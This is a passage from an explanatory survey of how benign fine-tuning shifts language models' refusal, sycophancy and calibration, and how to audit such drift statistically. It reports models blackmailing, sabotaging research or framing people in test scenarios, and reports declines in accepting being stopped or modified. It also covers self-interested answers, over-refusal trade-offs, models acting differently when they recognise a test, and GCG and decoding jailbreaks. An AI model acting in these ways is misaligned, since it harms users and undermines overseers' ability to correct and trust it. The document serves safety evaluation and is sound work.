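Many developers fine-tune in a language other than English but still run their safety tests in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fine-tuning language matters when the content stays the same in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They created 1,000 harmless prompt-answer pairs in English, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. With different seeds and settings, this produced 357 models, including the originals.

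The researchers also translated the 440 harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, and native speakers corrected the translations, so each model could be tested in both English and the language it was trained in. The most striking result was that Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after training in Portuguese, while training in English hardly changed how often it complied in English. Training in other languages generally reduced its compliance in English, so the results of an English test alone would have looked reassuring.

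The smallest model in each family changed the most. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each one complied with before and after training.

| Model | Training language | Prompts in English | Prompts in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | Same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
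| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | Same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | Same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

These rows are not typical of all nine languages, because the researchers chose Portuguese and Hindi for closer study after seeing that both produced the largest rises in Gemma 3 1B. They also trained quite aggressively. With a gentler setting, English training raised that model's compliance from 30.2% to 44.1%, which is less than half the original rise but still substantial.

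Lower compliance with harmful requests isn't always an improvement. Qwen3 0.6B also complied with fewer harmless requests after training, so it had probably become a worse model rather than a safer one. Some of the rises in compliance may reflect better language skills, since a model that writes poor Portuguese can't give much harmful help in it.

Hawkins and colleagues describe safety drift as "decoupled" from capability, which they measured with a shortened version of MMLU. Compliance with harmful prompts rose in both Gemma 3 1B, whose score rose, and Llama 3.2 1B, whose score fell. In three of the other models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or held steady. So a developer couldn't have used the benchmark to tell whether safety had improved or worsened. This finding is slightly weaker than a change in behaviour with a level score would be, because some models' scores moved,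 but compliance also varied widely among models whose scores stayed about the same.

The size of the internal change was no better a guide to how much compliance changed. The researchers measured how far training had moved the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In five of the six models, English training moved it furthest but often changed compliance the least. In both Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest rises in compliance.

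### When behaviour holds or improves

Fine-tuning doesn't always cause hidden harm. Cold training left Qwen-32b and GPT-4o about as accurate as before and slightly improved Llama-70b. Legal training changed Gemma-2 2B by less than one point on each of Paramkusham's two measures. A level score can also hide an improvement. In the calibration-reward experiment, the slightly less accurate model was far better calibrated.

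Such results are harder to get on purpose. None of the six training objectives compared earlier was clearly safer, and adding "safety" data can make a model less safe. Paramkusham mixed the domain data with replies from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In Gemma-2 2B, this raised the share of harmful requests not refused after healthcare training by a further 45 points, probably because most of the added replies were helpful answers rather than refusals. Training Gemma on those replies alone raised the share from 1.5% to 24.5%. The outcome also depended heavily on chance. Three finance runs that differed only in their random seed left 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests unrefused.

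Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, take a more systematic approach, choosing training examples that help with the task while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. The developer supplies a large pool of possible training examples, a small set of ideal ones for the task, and some "reference" prompts on which the model should keep behaving as it does now. Let g be the direction in which changing the weights would increase errors on the task fastest. The best small change to the weights, Δθ, then solves

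maximise −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

The first expression is the expected gain on the task. F is again the Fisher information matrix, here measuring the sensitivity of replies to the reference prompts, so ρ is a budget for drift, and ε limits the overall size of the change. When both limits matter, the solution is proportional to

−(F + αI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits. Suppose there are only two directions, equally useful for the task. The reference behaviour has a sensitivity of 9 to the first and 0 to the second, and α is 1. The solution then moves a tenth as far in the first direction as in the second (1/10 against 1/1). SAFE-DRIFT selects the examples whose combined effect comes closest to this ideal change, and the developer fine-tunes on them in the usual way.

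In tests on coding, medical questions, emotional support and instruction-following, the method did about as well on the task as other ways of selecting data, and the behaviours that the researchers had chosen to protect drifted less. The emotional support result is encouraging given the Oxford results, but the method protects only behaviour that the reference prompts represent. If the task depends on the same directions as the protected behaviour, the developer has to give up some task performance or some protection.

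The mathematical guarantee is also loose. If D is the average KL divergence from the starting model on the reference prompts, the average probability of a bad reply can rise by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 still allows a rise of 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of no more than one point would require a divergence of 0.0002 or less.

### Conditions for a hidden shift

The kind of training data has the best experimental support. The warm and cold models were trained on the same conversations and, for two of the models, with the same settings, so the style of the replies explains the difference far better than fine-tuning in general does. Choudhari and Singh also ran a controlled comparison, varying the personal information in their booking data. Subject labels such as "medical" are much less informative, as the split among Nakao and Takemoto's models shows.

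The evidence that social context in the prompt matters also comes from a controlled comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues put the same questions to the same models with and without added sentences, and the gap widened when those sentences expressed sadness or a false belief. Some of the damage also appeared on plain questions, so testing without social context would have missed only part of the shift.

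The evidence on language is also controlled, because it uses translations of the same training data and harmful prompts. Translation quality is the main weakness. Native speakers judged 17% of the Irish training examples they checked to be inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. The main experiments were also limited to models with at most four billion parameters.

Test format is a plausible reason why some scores held steady while others fell, but these studies didn't isolate it. In the Oxford study, the benchmarks with steady scores also differed from the others in subject, scoring and settings. A direct test would give the warm models the same MMLU questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as a user's message.

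The effect of model size is the least certain. The smallest Gemma changed more than the larger one, and the two sizes of MedGemma changed in opposite directions, but models of different sizes also differ in how they were trained. Warmth training increased errors in larger models too, including Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Larger models may even be harder to check. Of the five Oxford models, only the smallest, Llama-8b, had a drop in its MMLU score, so an MMLU check would have missed the other four.

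## How to design an audit of several behaviours

Suppose a broadband company wants a support chatbot. It fine-tunes an open chat model on 6,000 old conversations between customers and staff, and the new model diagnoses faults more accurately than the original. Before releasing it, the company wants to know what else has changed. Its main worry is sycophancy, because some of the staff placated angry customers by accepting whatever they said. It should also test refusal, which fine-tuning can weaken even when the data is harmless, and calibration, which fine-tuning often alters. The company and its results are invented, but the problems it has to plan for all come from published studies.

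### Which models to compare

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model shows the total change that customers will experience, but finding the cause requires a matched control. The company fine-tunes a second model on the same conversations, with the staff replies rewritten to check a customer's claim before accepting it. It keeps the number of examples, their length and the training settings the same. If the first model is more sycophantic than the control, the original placating replies are the likely cause.

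A matched control can't replace the starting model as the baseline, because the control may have drifted too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, using subtly harmful answers for some versions and correct answers to the same questions for others. The Llama model trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 19 points less often than the original. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions only with each other would not have revealed that loss.

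Fraser and colleagues used a different control that needs no rewriting by hand. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions in two instruction datasets. Its compliance with harmful requests rose far less than it did after training on the datasets' original answers. Because the training process was the same, this suggests that the larger rise came mainly from the new content in the original answers.

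The company also needs several runs of each recipe. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tune with different random seeds, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Suppose the company trains five versions, and they refuse 72%, 77%, 79%, 82% and 85% of 500 harmful prompts. The average is 79%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Chance variation with 500 prompts would account for at most about 1.8 points of standard deviation, so most of the spread comes from training, and adding prompts won't remove it. A 95% interval for the recipe's average runs from 73% to 85%.

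Customers will use only one of the five models, so that model has to pass the audit itself. If the company picks the model with the best score, that score is probably partly due to luck, so the company should test the model again on new prompts.

### Tests in both directions

Each behaviour can go wrong in two opposite ways, and a test of only one can make an overcorrection look like a success.

| Behaviour | Failure in one direction | Failure in the other |
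|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Adopts a wrong answer that the customer suggests; gives up a right answer when the customer objects | Rejects a valid correction; ignores a customer's distress |
| Calibration | Confidence above accuracy | Confidence below accuracy |
| Harmful requests | Complies with a plain request, a reworded one, or one spread over several messages | Declines a harmless request that sounds harmful |

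The company measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It adds ECE and AUROC to catch problems that this average can hide. Accuracy on ordinary support questions is the twelfth and last measure in the audit. The questions should also cover subjects outside broadband, since fine-tuning can change answers unrelated to the training data.

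Every model gets the same items, system prompt, chat template, temperature and limit on reply length, because small differences in the set-up can look like drift. In Kaplan's study, the unmodified model's results differed by up to about three points between servers. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned Llama models complied with more harmful requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear effect. If customers or staff can change a setting, the company should repeat the comparison at the other values they can choose.

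The setting most likely to hide a problem is whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan's main model, Qwen3.5-9B, can run with reasoning on or off. One version, trained on advice that was 75% harmful, was tested on questions about self-interest, which offer the model more resources, access or influence than its task needs. With reasoning on, it declined such offers about as often as the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. Allowing 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, was enough to hide about four-fifths of the difference. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money would be releasing a configuration it hasn't tested.

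The company must also decide how to count missing answers. Kaplan's correct-advice version ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, while the original model almost never did. In the main experiments Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, and a later experiment suggested that this hid part of the drift. Reporting unanswered questions separately avoids the problem.

### Setting limits in advance

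The company writes down how much each measure may worsen before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily justify whatever the model had scored. The limits should depend on the likely consequences. If the chatbot receives 200 harmful requests a week, a five-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate means it fails to refuse about ten more of them each week. The company might accept that for requests for mild insults but set a much stricter limit for requests for help with stalking.

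A limit on the change per update isn't enough for a model that the company updates regularly. If four updates each lowered the refusal rate by four points, all of them would pass a five-point limit, but the rate would have fallen by 16 points. The company therefore also sets a minimum refusal rate for every version.

### How many prompts

Kaplan's Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after training on correct advice. Kaplan had only 35 such questions, each asked twice, and the difference was within the noise. To see how many would be enough, suppose that two models each answer n different prompts and refuse shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The standard error of the difference is

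√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 100 prompts per model, the standard error is 5.3 points, so a fall of 8 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.4 points and the same fall is 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time.

At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 15 points with 100 prompts and 6.6 with 500, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. Kaplan calls this smallest change the minimum detectable drift and reports it for some comparisons that found little or no change.

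Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more sensitive, because a paired test removes the variation in how easy prompts are to refuse. Suppose that on 500 shared prompts, the fine-tuned model complies with 60 that the starting model refused and refuses 20 that the starting model complied with. Refusals fall by 40, or 8 percentage points. The other 420 prompts have the same outcome for both models and don't affect the paired test, which is called McNemar's test. If fine-tuning had made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and the standard error of the net change would be √(60 + 20), or about 8.9 prompts. The fall is therefore 4.5 standard errors, compared with 3.4 in the unpaired test.

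Rewording questions is an easy way to get more prompts, but the answers to different versions of a question tend to agree. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two batteries and had a model reword each one six ways, giving 180 prompts per battery. The similarity between versions multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three, so 180 prompts could give only as much precision as 60 independent ones. Resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, accounts for this when calculating an interval. It also works for ECE and AUROC, which have no equally simple formula for an interval. ECE tends to come out too high when there are few answers in each bin, so the company should use the same number of answers for every model.

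### Twelve chances of a false alarm

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. With twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The company's measures are probably correlated, which changes this figure, but it is still likely to be well above 5%.

When a company tests twelve measures for changes after fine-tuning, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the measures are related. The company ranks the twelve p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12 (0.0042), the next with 0.05/11 (0.0045), and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold. If the three smallest values are 0.001, 0.006 and 0.03, only the first counts as a detected change, though all three would count without the correction.

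Holm's correction makes real changes harder to detect. With separate prompts for each model, a single test requires about 340 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 87% to 79%. At Holm's strictest threshold, it requires about 600.

Another approach is to explore first and confirm later. Kaplan began with a small trial of seven kinds of behaviour, chose the two that seemed to have changed most, and wrote new questions for them. Aligned answers about self-interest fell by 18 points in the trial and 12 in the main experiment. Such shrinkage is common because the largest effects in a trial tend to be exaggerated by chance.

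### Showing that a behaviour has not got worse

A model passes a non-inferiority test only if there is evidence that any worsening is smaller than the limit. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass instead, a company that wants to release a model could improve its chances by testing less, because a very small test would almost never find a significant difference.

The company calculates a 90% interval for the change, and the model passes if the whole interval is below the limit. A model whose true worsening equals the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing, because only the upper end of the interval matters. Here are four of the company's results, from 500 shared items each, with a limit of 5 points. For the second row, the company used questions that both models answered correctly before the customer objected.

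| Failure | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | 90% interval for the rise (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to refuse a plain harmful request | 13.0% | 21.0% | 5.1 to 10.9 | Fails |
| Gives up a correct answer | 30.0% | 32.4% | −1.0 to 5.8 | Undecided |
| Declines a harmless request | 4.0% | 6.0% | 0.6 to 3.4 | Passes |
| Rejects a valid correction | 10.0% | 10.4% | −1.7 to 2.5 | Passes |

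A change's statistical significance doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. The rise in abandoned answers is not statistically significant, but it could be larger than the company is willing to accept. The rise in over-refusal is small enough to pass, even though it would be significant in a single test.

The company would need about 880 questions to settle the undecided result if the rise stayed at 2.4 points. It should write a fresh set of questions and decide its size beforehand, rather than keep adding questions and checking until the model passes, since each check is another chance to pass by luck.

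If release requires a pass on every measure, Holm's correction isn't needed for that decision. A model that exceeds one limit can be released only if the test for that measure wrongly passes it, and adding more requirements can't make that more likely. But more requirements do make a good model more likely to be rejected. If an unchanged model has a 90% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it has only a 28% chance of passing all of them. Raising that to 80% requires about a 98% chance on each test. If the two models have different outcomes on 16% of a measure's items, its test would need about 890 items, compared with 400 for an 80% chance of passing that test alone.

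### A profile or a single score

An average can hide a serious change in one behaviour. If refusal falls by 24 points and the other eleven measures stay the same, the average falls by only 2. In Kaplan's trial, the overall share of aligned answers fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18. Improvement in one behaviour can also offset harm in another, so the average might not change if a model flatters less but helps more with fraud.

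There is still a good case for a combined score. Someone has to make one decision from the results, and with twelve of them it is easy to emphasise the favourable ones. Averaging can also make it easier to detect a small decline spread over many behaviours. If all twelve measures worsen by 2 points, each with an independent standard error of 1.5, the change is 1.3 standard errors on any one measure but 4.6 on the average.

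The company can get most of both benefits by publishing the whole profile and basing release on the separate limits. It can add an average, with weights chosen beforehand, to check for broad decline. If it wants one number for ranking versions, it can divide each behaviour's worsening by its limit and use the largest result. This is safer than an average because a good result on one behaviour can't offset a bad result on another. In the results above, the largest is 8/5, or 1.6, for refusal.

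### When the judge misreads the model

Judge models make two kinds of error, and more data reduces only one of them, random inconsistency. When Kaplan's judge scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its random inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, far less than randomness in the models' answers. More questions therefore improved precision more than a better judge would have.

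When the same judge scores a model before and after a change, the judge's biases cancel out only if they affect both versions equally, so Kaplan's argument that consistent biases don't matter much does not always hold. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* found an exception after fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, including the multiple-choice science questions in ARC. Some Qwen versions then answered harmful requests with a single letter, as if the requests were exam questions. The judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these useless replies unsafe. Qwen3-8B's measured harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8% in the most accurate version trained on ARC, and this mislabelling probably caused at least some of the rise.

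Running the starting model twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because both sets of answers have the same style. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of the starting model's safe replies and 10% of the fine-tuned model's, the measured rate of harm will rise by eight percentage points even if neither model gave harmful help. The company therefore has people label a random sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them, then calculates the judge's error rate for each model. It also counts incoherent replies separately. To help identify them, the study recommends measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text.

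The choice of test can also reverse the result. The same study fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths. The final model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on BeaverTails prompts. The smallest Llama model, trained on general instructions, complied with more harmful requests as training continued, but Llama Guard classified fewer of its replies as harmful. A model can comply with a harmful request but answer too badly to be useful, so the audit needs to record compliance and harm separately.

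Even with a reliable judge, collecting only one reply per prompt can give misleading results. Fraser and colleagues asked one fine-tuned Llama model twice for abuse directed at Asian students. It refused and criticised the user the first time, but wrote a xenophobic attack the second time. They also found that results from repeated tests of one model varied more after fine-tuning than before. The company should therefore collect several replies to each prompt and average their scores before comparing models.

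Companies that use a hosted model may also want to check the provider's rules for safety testing before finalising the list of test items. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning partway through their tests of GPT-4o-mini, almost certainly because of the benchmark's prompts. The researchers had to drop ten prompts from the rest of the experiment.

### A model that should fail

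If an audit finds nothing, either the model hasn't changed or the audit can't detect the change. To tell which, the company runs the audit on a positive control, a model it has deliberately made worse. Kaplan used a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained only on subtly harmful medical advice. The table shows this model's results with reasoning on, beside those of the original and the matched control.

| Measure | Original | Correct advice | Harmful advice |
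|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned answers about self-interest | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 13% | 21% | 38% |

Training on harmful advice lowered the share of aligned answers about self-interest by 12 points compared with training on correct advice (95% interval 8 to 17). Compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% in the original model to 38%, but it also rose to 21% in the matched control, so the best estimate of the harmful content's effect is 17 points. Kaplan treats the small fall in acceptance of oversight as only suggestive.

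Testing an audit on an extremely bad model shows only that the audit can detect extreme damage, so Kaplan also trained versions with smaller shares of harmful advice. With reasoning off, aligned answers about self-interest fell by 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three quarters and 43 when all of it was. The 5-point fall was too small to detect reliably with 30 questions, even though the training data contained 1,500 harmful answers.

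Kaplan's main experiments did not measure sycophancy or calibration, so the instrument would need new questions for them. The broadband company also needs a positive control for each behaviour. It could train one model to agree with every customer, another to state 99% confidence every time and a third to comply with every request. If the first model passes the sycophancy test, the test needs more work.

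The questions also need to leave room for scores to change. In Kaplan's tests with reasoning on, the correct-advice version received the top score on a seven-point scale for 97% of its replies about self-interest, so the scale could hardly record an improvement. Questions that the starting model answers well about 70% or 80% of the time can show both improvement and decline.

### Keep the test different from the training

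Once a company knows how its audit works, it can train a model to pass. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic show that a good score may then mean little. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to pursue its goals, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 replies to similar situations in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies lowered it to about 1%.

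These gains did not carry over to a separate automated audit. A much smaller dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave them advice, looked nothing like the original test. Training on it achieved the same improvement on that test and a better result on the separate audit, using 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

The experiment concerned serious misconduct by an AI agent, so it doesn't show that training against sycophancy or jailbreaks will generalise as badly. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the target is sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak. But a company that does this can't then use that kind of jailbreak to measure general robustness.

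The prompts held back for testing the broadband chatbot should include patterns that don't appear in its training data. If the company trains the model to keep a correct answer when a customer writes "Are you sure?", it should also test the model with messages that cite an invented expert, make a long emotional complaint or rely on an unstated false assumption. It also needs a set of questions that the people choosing the training data never see. Some of these should look like real customer messages, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

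### What developers publish

Large AI companies publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests and often compare it with the previous version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a profile is useful. Compared with Opus 5, the model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages, mainly on requests about illegal substances, and it rarely over-refused. In longer conversations, its safety improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

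Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports the opposite trade-off. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The card also reports a marked reduction in sycophancy, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

Coverage varies between companies and releases. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, as mentioned at the start, has no heading for sycophancy.

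Audits can also leave out how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that this recognition had influenced Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its automated audit conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the model's good results.

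### Auditing the repair

The broadband chatbot failed on refusal, so the company has to repair it, and the control helps the company decide how. If the control also fails to refuse about 20% of harmful requests, the placating replies are not the main cause, and rewriting them won't help much. The company could instead add refusals to the training data or change the model's weights directly.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose a repair of the second kind, called SPECTRA. They first find a refusal direction, r, which is the difference between the original model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They then change selected weights in the fine-tuned model so that a layer's output h becomes

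h + α(rᵀΠh)r

where α sets the strength of the repair and Π keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. The idea is that harmful prompts will trigger a strong push towards refusal and harmless ones hardly any. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Harmless prompts may activate some of the same directions, and if rᵀΠh is negative, the change pushes away from refusal. Only tests on both kinds of prompt can show what the repair does.

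In an early experiment on a medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues tried simpler variants that left out Π. The table shows attack success rates in percent for two of them. The decoding attacks change how the model picks its words, and GCG automatically searches for wording that gets past the model's refusals.

| Version | Plain requests | Decoding attack, with chat template | Decoding attack, without template | GCG |
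|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Original model's refusal direction | 0.0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned model's direction minus the original's | 3.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 4 |

Both variants look equally good against GCG, but the second also made the model comply with some plain requests it had previously refused. Chhabra and colleagues planned to test the full method on refusal, jailbreaks and accuracy, but not on sycophancy or calibration.

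A repair can worsen the behaviour it is meant to fix. SafeLoRA adjusts a fine-tuned model's weight changes to fit the direction of the developer's original safety training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* tested it on models trained to answer science questions. For Qwen3-8B, even the safest SafeLoRA version was harmful more often than ordinary LoRA (6.6% against 5.7%), and its accuracy was almost ten points lower. On school maths, SafeLoRA made the same model safer and more accurate.

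Suppose the broadband company adds refusals to its training data, and the new model refuses 88% of harmful requests, one point more than the starting model. It also refuses 12% of harmless requests, up from 4% in the starting model, with an interval for the rise of 5.7 to 10.3 points, so it fails a test that the first fine-tune passed. The company can try adding harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, but it would then have to run all twelve tests again on the resulting model.
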